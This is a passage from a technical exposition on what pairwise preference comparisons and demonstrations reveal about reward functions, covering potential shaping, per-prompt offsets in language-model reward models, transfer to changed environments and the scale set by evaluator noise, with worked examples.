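The leftover term disappears because D has only finitely many values and the powers of γⁿ shrink towards zero. The right-hand side does not depend on x₀, so D has the same value on every possible transition. Comparisons of clips of one fixed length therefore determine the rewards of possible transitions up to a single added constant, but do not determine the rewards of impossible transitions.

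Comparisons of short clips reveal far more about individual rewards than comparisons of full trajectories, which leave almost as many free numbers in the reward function as there are states. Although a full trajectory contains every clip that could be cut from it, an evaluator who compares two full trajectories judges only their total rewards.

Comparing clips of different lengths removes the ambiguity about the constant. Adding d to every reward raises the return of an n-step clip by d(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which grows with n, so comparing 10-step clips with 20-step clips would determine d, just as comparing one-step with two-step fragments did.

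The result depends on how the experimenter handles the end of a task. If the recording continues after the end, some clips consist of n steps in the terminal state. These clips return 0 under every reward function, so C must be 0. The formula then makes D zero on every possible transition, so no constant remains.

If the recording stops when the task ends, the argument fails for transitions near the end because fewer than n transitions follow them. In the example, the only two-step clips that stop by the end of the task are A to W to the end and A to L to the end. Comparing them determines the gap of 4 between their returns, but the rewards of the safe transition and the B transition could be anything because neither clip includes them.

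### Fixed-length clips without a discount

The derivation needs γ below 1, whereas Christiano and colleagues summed the rewards in a clip without a discount. At γ = 1 the relation between the overlapping clips becomes

D(x₀) = D(xₙ),

and it no longer forces D to be constant. All it requires is that D repeats every n steps.

Suppose a process always alternates between two states, X and Y, and we add 1 to the reward for moving from X to Y and subtract 1 from the reward for moving back. A clip with an even number of steps contains each move equally often, so its total reward stays the same, and no comparison of such clips can reveal the change. With an odd number of steps, clips that begin at X gain 1 and clips that begin at Y lose 1, so comparing clips that begin at X with clips that begin at Y reveals the change.

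A discount removes this exception in theory but may do little in practice. Suppose both rewards are 0 before the change and the clips have two steps. With γ = 0.9, a clip from X now returns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and a clip from Y returns −0.1, so with β = 1 the evaluator prefers the clip from X with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55 instead of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the probability is about 0.505. An experimenter would need about 40,000 answers to the same question to reduce the standard error to half of that 0.005 difference.

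The exception also depends on the strict alternation. If the agent could choose to stay at X for a step, clips would mix the moves in different proportions, and the comparisons would again leave only a constant undetermined. Most environments give the agent this much freedom. But a data set can lack variety even when the environment allows it. If every clip showed a robot walking with the same regular gait for a whole number of strides, moving reward from one phase of the stride to another would not change any clip's total reward.

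### Pairs that begin in the same state

If the two full trajectories in each pair always start in the same state, as when an experimenter resets a simulator to the same position before each attempt, the evaluator's answers determine the returns from each starting state up to a constant. Each starting state has its own constant because no comparison links it to the others.

When only trajectories with the same starting state are compared, the earlier proof still produces a single potential Φ, because its reasoning also holds for routes from different starting states. The only condition dropped is that Φ must have the same value k at every starting state. These comparisons therefore determine the reward function up to arbitrary potential shaping and a mask of unreachable transitions.

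As the last section showed, unequal potentials at A and B change only the comparisons between a trajectory from A and one from B. For example, setting Φ(B) = 1 and every other potential to 0 raises the probability of preferring safe to B from 0.5 to σ(1) ≈ 0.731.

This change doesn't show up if the evaluator never compares a trajectory from A with one from B. B has only one trajectory, so without such pairs the reward of the B transition could be anything. Six rewards matter in the example. Comparisons within A determine only two numbers, the gaps from safe to W and from safe to L. Adding comparisons across starting states determines three, and comparing all fragments determines all six rewards.

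Comparing one trajectory from A with one from B, enough times to estimate the probability accurately, fixes the difference between the two states' constants. A process with m starting states needs m − 1 such comparisons, chosen so that they connect all the starting states, directly or through a chain. The remaining freedom in the reward function is then the k-initial shaping of Theorem 3.9.

Shaping preserves the optimal policies, so the extra freedom is harmless to an engineer who only wants the best behaviour from each starting state. But it can mislead anyone who uses the learned reward to compare behaviour from different starting states. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove this for distributions of trajectories, such as the mix a robot produces over many attempts, ranked by expected return. Potential shaping preserves the order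 of two distributions if they have the same distribution of starting states, but otherwise some potential reverses it.

Shaping lowers the expected return of a distribution by the average potential of its starting states, so reversing a ranking requires a potential whose average is higher under the distribution that currently ranks first. In their proof, Muslimani and colleagues give the same positive potential to every starting state that is more common in that distribution than in the other, and 0 to all other states. They make the positive potential just large enough to overcome the gap in expected return.

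Suppose one robot in the example starts at A in 80% of its attempts and always gambles there, so its expected return is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Another starts at A in 30% of its attempts and always plays safe, so its expected return is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1. The gambling robot's expected return is higher by 0.8, and its share of attempts starting at A is higher by 0.5, so any potential above 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 at A reverses their ranking. With Φ(A) = 1.8, the gambling robot's expected return becomes 1.8 − 0.8 × 1.8 = 0.36 and the safe robot's becomes 1 − 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.46, even though gambling is still the best action at A.

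An evaluator who only compares full trajectories that begin in the same state can give identical answers under two different reward functions. Two teams could therefore fit the same unlimited data perfectly and still disagree about which robot performs better, because the robots started in different places.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a score between −1 and 1 for how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's ranking. They want reward functions that differ only by shaping to receive the same score, and they prove that this holds if and only if the two trajectories in each ranked pair have the same distribution of starting states. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, they therefore used 12 trajectories from a small grid world with one fixed starting state. The participants had to pick which of two reward functions trained better policies.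 They succeeded 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The study was small, and the ranking came from the task's own performance measure instead of a human expert. Still, pairs from a single starting state were enough for this choice.

### Answers to the same prompt

Language model training is the most common case in which the compared pairs share a starting state. An annotator compares two responses to the same prompt, the text a user might send. Developers then use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a network that assigns a score to each response. Each prompt is a starting state, each response is a single action, and the process ends after the response. Because the annotator never compares responses to different prompts, every prompt has its own free constant.

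*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) states this directly for language models. It defines two reward functions r and r′ as equivalent if some function δ of the prompt x alone satisfies

r′(y | x) = r(y | x) + δ(x) for every prompt x and response y.

Two reward functions that differ only by an offset δ(x) for each prompt x have the same Bradley–Terry loss on any set of pairs that compare responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons can therefore determine only the difference in reward between two responses to a prompt. The offset is the shaping term from the previous section. If Φ = 0 at the end of each response, shaping adds −Φ(x) to the reward of every response to x, so δ(x) = −Φ(x). A data set with 10,000 prompts leaves 10,000 offsets undetermined.

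If we treat each word as an action and the text so far as the state, the comparisons leave even more of the reward undetermined, because each partial response also has a free potential. The comparisons determine the differences between the total rewards of whole responses, but not how much reward each word contributes. A reward model that gives one score to a complete response avoids this part of the ambiguity.

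The offsets are harmless for some uses. If a developer generates ten responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the offset shifts all ten scores equally and doesn't change which one is kept.

Developers often use the scores to train a language model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more probable in small steps. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* proves that PPO is not invariant, meaning that it can make different updates for two equivalent reward functions even when the prompts and responses are the same.

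A simpler algorithm shows how an offset can affect the updates. Suppose a model gives two responses to a prompt with equal probability, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. The algorithm samples one response and raises its log-odds by half its score. Sampling the better response raises its log-odds by 0.5, and sampling the worse one changes nothing, so the average update is 0.25 in favour of the better response. If an offset of 10 makes the scores 11 and 10, sampling the better response raises its log-odds by 5.5, and sampling the worse one lowers the better response's log-odds by 5. The average update is still 0.25, but single updates vary about 20 times as much, and half of them strongly favour the worse response.

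PPO reduces this problem by subtracting an estimate of the expected score before each update. An exact estimate would remove the offset completely, but PPO has to learn the estimate from the scores. While the estimate is wrong for some prompts, their offsets still affect the updates.

Offsets matter most when a developer compares scores from different prompts. Suppose a reward model scores the responses to one prompt 3 and 1, and the responses to another prompt 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the best two of the four responses as training data gets one from each prompt. Adding 4 to both scores for the second prompt changes no comparison that an annotator could have made, but the developer now keeps both responses to that prompt and neither response to the first.

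Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this affects the quality of the selected responses. In one experiment they used 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They scored the responses with each of six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then changed only the offsets. For each prompt they generated a separate set of reference responses and subtracted the reward model's average score on these from the score of every rated response.

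Subtracting the offsets made the selection worse for all six models, even though the training comparisons leave the offsets undetermined and they could have been noise. With the original scores, the selected responses had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses and lowered the average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the average fell by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points.

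The original offsets must therefore have contained information about quality, even though any offsets would fit the preference data equally well. They come from the way the network generalises. One network scores responses to every prompt, so if it learns from some prompts that evasive answers lose comparisons, it will probably also give evasive answers to other prompts low scores, even where every response is evasive.

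*Reviving The Classics* (2025) discusses the assumption that reward varies regularly across prompts, which lets a model generalise from some prompts to others. For example, changing one word of a prompt without changing its meaning will probably not change which responses are helpful, so the scores for the two prompts should be comparable. But the reward might vary so irregularly that what a model learns about one prompt does not transfer to another. Preference data that only compare responses to the same prompt cannot test whether the offsets themselves vary regularly across prompts.

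Developers can also determine the offsets with extra data. In another experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models on ratings instead of comparisons. For each prompt, the usual squared error between scores and ratings splits into two parts:

average squared error = spread of the errors within the prompt + (average score − average rating)².

Adding an offset to a prompt's scores changes only the squared term, not the spread. Training on the spread alone therefore gives a model no more information about the offsets than training on comparisons does. The researchers trained models of two sizes on 5,239 prompts in three ways: with both terms, with the spread alone, and with both terms but with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. They tested the models on 1,123 other prompts, again keeping the top 30% of responses.

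For the larger size, the model with the correct averages selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model trained on the spread alone, and 0.111 points higher than those selected by the model with shuffled averages. The advantage appeared in all five repetitions. Yet the model trained on the spread alone was slightly better than the model with the correct averages at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs right against 75.3%), so it would have scored higher on a benchmark that tests only such pairs, despite selecting worse data.

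A difference of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 4 is modest, partly because the networks already generalise to useful offsets without help. The gain also depends on what counts as quality. Human ratings can be higher for one prompt than another because the prompt is easier to answer well, and a developer who wants a balanced set of prompts may not want to reward that.

For the earlier comparisons of full trajectories, exact scores added only one number, the constant k. When annotators never compare across prompts, ratings add one number for every prompt, so they are much more valuable.

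Comparing responses to different prompts would also determine the offsets between prompts. *Reviving The Classics* points out that if people base all their choices on a single scalar reward, every pair of a prompt and a response has a value that they can compare with any other. A chain of such comparisons through all the prompts would then leave only one undetermined constant for the whole data set, as in Theorem 3.9. But people may not have such a scale. An annotator asked to choose between a correct proof and a good recipe may judge each response by how well it serves its own prompt, and the offsets will then reflect that standard.

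## Why do comparisons reveal how reward is split among outcomes?

A language model's response to a prompt is its own outcome, so rewarding the action is the same as rewarding the outcome. Gambling at A is different because it leads to W or L, and the agent can't control which. Suppose the reward is 2 for entering either state, instead of 4 for W and 0 for L. This even split is a successor-state redistribution, because gambling still earns 2 on average. Someone watching a demonstrator act in this process could never detect the change, but it alters five of the evaluator's six choice probabilities.

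### What a demonstrator's choices depend on

A demonstrator at A must choose before the outcome is known, so the choice can depend only on the average value of gambling. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 3.1) that the Q-function of any policy determines the reward function up to successor-state redistribution.

The proof rearranges the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of the actions that follow it:

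Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γQ(s′, a′)],

where s′ comes from the environment and a′ from the policy. Moving the last term to the other side gives

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[Q(s′, a′)].

We can therefore calculate the expected reward of every action from Q. We can also calculate Q from the expected rewards, because the Bellman equation has exactly one solution for any given expected rewards. So two reward functions have the same Q-function exactly when every action has the same expected reward under both, which is the definition of successor-state redistribution. The same is true of the optimal Q-function. In the example, Q⋆(A, gamble) = 2 and Q⋆(A, safe) = 1 under either split.

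A Boltzmann-rational policy depends on the reward only through the optimal Q-function, so it can't reveal a redistribution either. By Theorem 3.3, the policy determines the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping, where the potential may differ between starting states.

To prove it, we first recover the advantages from the policy. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and is also the most frequent one, so if a⋆ is that action,

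A⋆(s, a) = (1/β) log(π(a | s) / π(a⋆ | s)).

In the example, the demonstrator gambles with probability 0.731 and plays safe with probability 0.269. With β = 1, the advantage of "safe" is log(0.269/0.731) = −1, as expected.

It remains to find which reward functions have the same advantages. Redistribution doesn't change Q⋆, and shaping lowers both Q⋆(s, a) and V⋆(s) by Φ(s), so neither affects their difference. Conversely, suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same advantages. Shape R₁ with the potential Φ(s) = V₁⋆(s) − V₂⋆(s), which is zero at terminal states. The new optimal Q-function is

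Q₁⋆(s, a) − V₁⋆(s) + V₂⋆(s) = A⋆(s, a) + V₂⋆(s) = Q₂⋆(s, a).

The shaped version of R₁ now has the same optimal Q-function as R₂, so by Theorem 3.1 the two differ only by a redistribution.

Many methods assume a maximum causal entropy policy instead, which maximises expected return plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably. Skalse and colleagues show that this assumption leaves exactly the same ambiguity.

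Recordings of a demonstrator show outcomes, but they don't reveal how reward is split among them. Someone who gambles a hundred times will reach W about fifty times, but those gambles would reach W equally often if W gave no reward, because the environment decides how often it happens. Such recordings determine the policy in every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues find that they leave the same ambiguity about the reward as the policy itself, and also leave the reward on unreachable transitions undetermined.

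### What a comparison adds

An evaluator judges a trajectory after the outcome has occurred. The table compares the demonstrator's and the evaluator's behaviour under the two splits, with β = 1.

| Choice | W pays 4, L pays 0 | Both pay 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator gambles at A | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Evaluator prefers W to safe | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Evaluator prefers L to safe | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Evaluator prefers W to L | 0.982 | 0.5 |
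| Evaluator prefers safe to B | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can locate the difference by splitting a trajectory's return into three parts:

G(ξ) = V⋆(s₀) + [A⋆(s₀, a₀) + γA⋆(s₁, a₁) + …] + [ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + …],

where ℓₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + γV⋆(sₜ₊₁) − Q⋆(sₜ, aₜ).

The term ℓₜ is the luck at step t, meaning how much better the outcome was than the action's expected value. It averages to zero over the possible outcomes. The identity holds because A⋆ + ℓ equals R + γV⋆(sₜ₊₁) − V⋆(sₜ) at each step, and the V⋆ terms cancel along the trajectory just as potentials do.

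| Trajectory | Value of the start | Advantage | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 0 | +2 | 4 |
| L | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The even split sets the luck of both gambles to 0 and changes nothing else. A demonstrator's policy reveals only the advantages, but the evaluator's comparisons depend on the whole return, including the luck.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to compare two ways of learning a reward from demonstrations. One method finds the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. The other finds the reward under which the demonstrator's recorded behaviour comes closest to optimal. The two methods agree with unlimited data. With finite data, they still agree if transitions are deterministic, but random transitions leave a luck term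 that doesn't average out exactly.

Could some potential shaping compensate for a redistribution, so that the evaluator missed it after all? Suppose a redistribution changes the rewards by D and leaves every comparison of full trajectories unchanged. By Theorem 3.9, D must equal γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every reachable transition. Since D averages zero for each action,

Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] for every reachable state s.

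Let M be the largest absolute value of Φ on any reachable state. The average on the right is at most M in absolute value, so every potential is at most γM in absolute value, and therefore M ≤ γM. Since γ < 1, M = 0 and so D = 0. Comparisons of full trajectories therefore detect every redistribution that changes the reward of a reachable transition.

Comparisons and Q-values complement each other for the same reason. The Q-values determine that leaving W earns 0, which comparisons of full trajectories leave open, but they don't determine how the gamble's average of 2 is split between W and L. If an expert could both compare trajectories and state the exact value of each action, those answers would determine all six rewards.

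### When the difference disappears

If every action has only one possible outcome, the expected reward of an action is the reward of that outcome. A redistribution can then change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which neither demonstrations nor comparisons can reveal. The only remaining difference is that comparisons across starting states restrict the potential at those states, while demonstrations don't.

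Language models fit this case if we treat a whole response as one action. *IR³* (2026) learns a reward from a trained model's behaviour by training a classifier to distinguish its responses from a baseline model's. The method assumes that training multiplied the probability of each response by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. It recovers the reward up to one constant for each prompt, the same offset that remains when annotators compare only responses to the same prompt.

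Restricting the reward to the form R(s, a) also seems to remove the difference between Boltzmann policies and Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories. Under this restriction, reward cannot be redistributed among outcomes, and the Q-function determines the reward completely. Skalse and colleagues conclude in an appendix that the policies and comparisons then have the same invariances, but this conclusion needs two qualifications.

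As before, unequal potentials at A and B change the evaluator's choices but not the demonstrator's. The classes can therefore be the same only if there is one starting state, or if the evaluator never compares trajectories that start in different states.

The conclusion can also fail with a single starting state when transitions are random. Skalse points out that shaping and redistribution together can produce a reward of the form R(s, a) even when neither could do so alone. The combined change is

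R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

and it allows any potential at all. Suppose gambling pays 2 whatever happens and leaving W or L pays 0. Take Φ(W) = 1, Φ(L) = −1 and zero elsewhere. Gambling still pays 2, because the two potentials average zero, but leaving W now pays −1 and leaving L pays 1. The demonstrator still gambles with probability 0.731. The evaluator used to be indifferent between the W and L trajectories, which both returned 2. They now return 1.1 and 2.9, so the probability of preferring W falls from 0.5 to σ(−1.8) ≈ 0.142. Luck that can't enter the reward for gambling has entered the reward for the next step.

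The restriction is often harmless when someone designs a task, since extra states can represent the outcomes. Skalse and colleagues warn that it is a stronger assumption when we learn from people, because the data may not include those states. We would then be assuming that the person cares how an action turns out only because it affects what happens later.

The difference also disappears if the evaluator compares policies by their expected returns. Choosing between always gambling at A and always playing safe there, such an evaluator picks gambling with probability σ(2 − 1) ≈ 0.731 under either split. Adding "W for certain" as an option would reveal the split, but no policy in this process guarantees W.

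People may judge recordings this way without being asked. An evaluator who thinks gambling was the right decision might prefer the L trajectory to the safe one despite the bad luck. If the evaluator always judged the decision by its expected return, they would prefer W to safe with probability 0.731, L to safe with the same probability, and W to L with probability 0.5. An algorithm that assumes evaluators compare the trajectories' actual returns would fit these answers perfectly by assigning a reward of 2 to each outcome, so it would learn an even split from an evaluator whose true rewards were 4 and 0.

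Demonstrators can also reveal the split if they care about risk. Skalse notes that most methods assume demonstrators ignore risk, although people often care about it. Suppose a cautious demonstrator ranks actions by the expected square root of the return. The original gamble scores ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, the same as playing safe, so the demonstrator gambles half the time. The even split scores √2 ≈ 1.41, and the probability of gambling rises to σ(0.41) ≈ 0.60. Theorem 3.3 doesn't apply to this demonstrator because their choices depend on more than expected reward.

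### When the odds change

As long as gambling leads to W half the time, the even split is harmless, because every policy has the same expected return under it as under the true rewards. In a new environment where gambling reaches W only one time in ten, the true rewards make gambling worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4, so the agent should play safe and earn 1. Under the even split gambling is still worth 2, so an agent trained on it would gamble and earn an average true reward of 0.4.

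Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Skalse and colleagues generalises this. Take any reward function R₁, the old transition probabilities τ₁, the new ones τ₂, and any function L(s, a) whatsoever. Then some redistribution R₂ of R₁ under τ₁ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a), with s′ distributed according to τ₂(· | s, a),

for every state and action where τ₁ and τ₂ differ. Wherever the odds have changed, the learned reward of an action could be anything.

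The proof treats each state and action separately. Write the unknown rewards of the possible next states as a list of numbers r. They have to satisfy two linear equations:

τ₁ · r = the old expected reward, and τ₂ · r = L(s, a).

Two such equations could contradict each other only if one list of probabilities were a multiple of the other. Both lists sum to 1, so the multiple would have to be 1 and the lists would be equal. The two lists differ, so a solution always exists. Where the probabilities haven't changed, R₂ can assign the same rewards as before.

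In the example, the solutions assign 2 + d to W and 2 − d to L, for any number d. Under the new odds, gambling is worth 0.1(2 + d) + 0.9(2 − d) = 2 − 0.8d.

| Reward for W | Reward for L | Value of gambling, old odds | Value of gambling, new odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −120.5 | 124.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 129.5 | −125.5 | 2 | −100 |

The last two rows are extreme, and few learning algorithms would produce them. The even split is much more likely, because it has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. An algorithm that fits demonstrations and penalizes large rewards would produce the even split rather than the true rewards.

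The theorem applies however little the odds change, but a small change in the odds can greatly change the value of gambling only if the rewards are enormous. If W's probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, gambling is worth 2 − 0.02d, which equals 100 only when d = −4,900. If we know that every reward is between −10 and 10, then d is between −8 and 8, and gambling is worth between 1.84 and 2.16 under the new odds, so it still beats playing safe. If W's probability falls to 0.1 instead, gambling could be worth anything from −4.4 to 8.4, so we can't tell whether it still beats playing safe.

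Skalse states the pessimistic conclusion without such limits. If redistribution leaves the data unchanged, then any change of odds, however small and even for one action, can give the learned reward the wrong optimal policies. He also shows that the reward functions consistent with the data can then be as far apart as his measure of distance allows. The measure ignores the overall size of the rewards, which helps to explain why it doesn't help if the two environments are close. A guarantee based on a limit, like the one above, depends on how much is at stake in each choice compared with the limit. If playing safe gave a reward of 1.95 instead of 1, we could no longer tell from the range of 1.84 to 2.16 which choice is better.

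A similar error can occur even in an unchanged environment if the demonstrator is wrong about the odds. Someone who believes that W has a probability of 0.1 values gambling at 0.4 and gambles with probability σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.354. A learner that assumes even odds will conclude that gambling earns 0.4 on average and recommend playing safe, although gambling is worth 2. Skalse proves that every model that can't detect redistribution is vulnerable to errors about the transition probabilities. Comparisons of finished trajectories avoid this problem because neither the evaluator nor the learner needs to know the odds.

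### How far comparison-based rewards transfer

Comparisons of full trajectories leave k-initial shaping undetermined, but shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The earlier example of k-initial shaping gave the W, L and safe trajectories returns of 2, −2 and −1. Under the new odds, gambling has an expected return of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6, which is 0.6 less than playing safe, the same gap as under the true rewards. Skalse proves a converse, that only potential shaping and positive scaling preserve a person's preferences between all possible distributions of trajectories from a given state.

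This transfer requires that the new environment contain no transitions that were unreachable in the old one. "Safe" never led from A to W in training, so the comparisons don't constrain R(A, safe, W), and a learned value of −1,000 would fit them. If "safe" leads to W once in a hundred attempts in the new environment, the learned reward makes it worth about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) ≈ −9, and the agent will gamble for 0.4 instead. Comparing fragments doesn't help, because the training environment can't produce the missing transitions. An experimenter would have to show the evaluator simulated recordings of them. Skalse and colleagues add that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward will mostly reflect the algorithm's tendencies.

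A changed discount causes trouble even when every transition is familiar. Suppose the comparisons used a discount of γ₁ and the agent will use γ₂. The shaping term splits into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for the new discount, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal. The leftover term (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) rewards the agent for entering states with a high potential, and no other term cancels it.

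If Φ(W) = Φ(L) = −20 in the example and all other potentials are 0, entering W gives a reward of 4 − 18 = −14, entering L gives −18, and leaving either gives 20. With γ = 0.9, the W and L trajectories still return 4 and 0, so no comparison of full trajectories reveals the change. With γ = 0.8, they return 2 and −2, so gambling is worth 0 on average. Gambling is worth 2 under the true rewards with either discount, but an agent trained on the shaped rewards with γ = 0.8 would choose the safe option. The leftover term, 0.1 × (−20) = −2, accounts for the entire drop from 2 to 0.

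Here any common potential below −10 at W and L would reverse the decision. If the discount fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a potential below −2.5 would be enough. Skalse proves that this problem affects all data sources that can't detect shaping, including the usual models of demonstrators. If the discount changes at all, the data no longer guarantee the right optimal policies, unless the agent's actions never affect which state comes next, in which case the agent never has to weigh a smaller reward now against a larger one later.

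This affects comparisons less than demonstrations, because the k-initial condition rules out some potentials. If a process never ends and can start in any state, the potential must be the same everywhere, so it only adds a constant to the reward at every step, which changes no decision. In a process that never ends, comparisons of clips of one fixed length also determine the rewards of all possible transitions up to a constant. An engineer who expects to change the discount or the transition probabilities therefore has a reason to prefer short clips to full trajectories.

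### Demonstrations in more than one environment

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the known results on demonstrations from finite to continuous states and actions. Demonstrations in a single environment still determine a reward of the form R(s, a) only up to potential shaping and changes on states and actions that the demonstrator never visits. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the same limit to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar, and emphasises that richer data from the same environment don't remove it.

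The lecture note also considers rewards that depend only on the state. Demonstrations determine these up to a constant if and only if no potential except a constant one makes

Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

the same for every action in s. The example fails this test. Setting Φ(W) = 1, Φ(L) = −1 and all other potentials to 0 gives an average next potential of 0 whether the agent gambles or plays safe. Demonstrations therefore can't detect a change that moves one unit of reward from leaving W to leaving L. With the odds at 0.1, the average next potential after gambling would be −0.8, and demonstrations would reveal it.

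Combining the two environments solves the problem in this case. Write w, l and g for the returns of the W, L and safe trajectories. With β = 1, the log-odds of gambling are 1 in the old environment and −0.6 in the new one, so

0.5w + 0.5l = g + 1, and 0.1w + 0.9l = g − 0.6.

The solution is w = g + 3 and l = g − 1, the same two gaps that the evaluator's comparisons revealed in a single environment.

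*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports earlier findings that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and studies how to choose the environments so that the expert gives as few demonstrations as possible. The choice affects how precisely we can estimate the gap between w and l, which is the difference in log-odds divided by the difference in W's probability. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, we divide by 0.4, so an error in the measured log-odds becomes 2.5 times as large. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.49, we divide by 0.01, and the error becomes 100 times as large.

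Results of this kind usually assume that the reward has the form R(s, a). If it can also depend on the next state, two environments may not be enough. By Theorem 3.1, each environment gives only one equation per action, for its expected reward. An action with n possible outcomes has n unknown rewards that appear in no other action's equation, so demonstrations can't separate them without at least n different sets of outcome probabilities. But unlimited comparisons of full trajectories in one environment determine the differences between the n returns, for any n.

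Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly demonstrations can reveal a reward function when the learner designs the tasks. They assume an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1. In each task, the demonstrator starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state whose reward is 0. If the demonstrator stays, the state's reward plus a known bonus set by the learner must be at least zero. By adjusting the bonuses after each task, the learner halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. Ten demonstrations narrow each range from a width of 2 to about 0.002.

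Amin and colleagues also study a learner that can't choose its tasks. It may never identify the reward, because the same task might come up every time. The learner proposes a policy for each task and receives a demonstration only when that policy falls short of the best one by more than ε. For any sequence of tasks, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is one less than the number of states. A learner with an ambiguous reward can therefore still act well in most new environments, provided somebody corrects it when the probabilities of outcomes change.

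## What fixes the scale of the reward?

The earlier results assume that we know the inverse temperature β. The log-odds of a choice determine only the product of β and the difference in return, so if we don't know β, we can multiply every reward by a positive number c, divide β by c, and fit the choices equally well.

Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves all six choice probabilities in the example unchanged. When β is unknown, comparisons of full trajectories therefore determine the reward up to k-initial shaping, positive scaling and a mask of unreachable transitions. Comparisons of all fragments then determine it up to positive scaling and a mask of impossible transitions.

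The ratios between differences in return don't depend on β. The W trajectory beats the safe one by three times as much as the safe one beats L. Knowing one of these differences would therefore fix the whole scale. If we learned from another source that the safe trajectory returns 1 more than L, the log-odds of 1 between them would imply that β = 1.

The same reasoning lets us compare evaluators who share a reward function but differ in how carefully they choose. If a second evaluator prefers W to safe with probability σ(1.5) ≈ 0.818, their β is half the first evaluator's. Knowing one evaluator's β is enough to work out the β of everyone else in the group.

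### The unit of measurement

The noise gives the learned reward its unit. Suppose the evaluator perceives each trajectory's return with a random error added and picks the trajectory that seems better. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve) with scale 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann comparison. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) includes a proof that the Bradley–Terry model is the special case of such a random-score model in which the scores follow Gumbel distributions of one fixed shape.

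Comparisons measure returns only in units of the evaluator's error. The standard deviation of these errors is π/(β√6), or about 1.28 when β = 1, so the W trajectory's lead of 3 over the safe one is about 2.3 standard deviations. If we double the rewards and halve β, the lead and the standard deviation both double, so the lead is still about 2.3 standard deviations.

Economists face the same problem when they fit logit models to choices, such as how people travel to work. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* describes the usual convention of setting the error variance to π²/6, which corresponds to β = 1. Each fitted coefficient then depends on the size of the unobserved factors as well as on people's tastes. If the standard deviation of those factors is twice as large in one city as in another, that city's coefficients will be half as large even if its residents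 have the same tastes. The ratio of two coefficients, such as the money a traveller would pay to save an hour, remains comparable because the size of the error cancels.

Reward models have the same property. If an engineer sets β = 1 and trains one model on careful annotators' answers and another on hurried annotators' answers, the first model's rewards will have a larger scale, even if both groups want the same thing.

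### What an evaluator who never errs reveals

As we saw, unlimited noisy answers can distinguish reward functions that unlimited perfect answers cannot. Losing this distinction is serious when the reward functions have different optimal policies. Suppose we cut the reward for entering W from 4 to 1.5.

| | W pays 4 | W pays 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the four returns | W, then safe and B tied, then L | W, then safe and B tied, then L |
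| Expected return of gambling | 2 | 0.75 |
| Best action at A | gamble | safe |
| Noisy evaluator prefers W to safe (β = 1) | 0.953 | 0.622 |

The perfect evaluator answers all six questions the same way in both cases, although the best action differs. Any reward above 1 for W gives this order, but gambling is the best action only if that reward is above 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.11 that k-initial shaping, positive scaling and masks of unreachable transitions preserve the noiseless order of full trajectories. They present this as a bound because other changes may also preserve the order. In the example, changing the gaps around the safe trajectory from 3 and 1 to 0.5 and 1 preserves the order, but no combination of shaping and scaling can produce that change.

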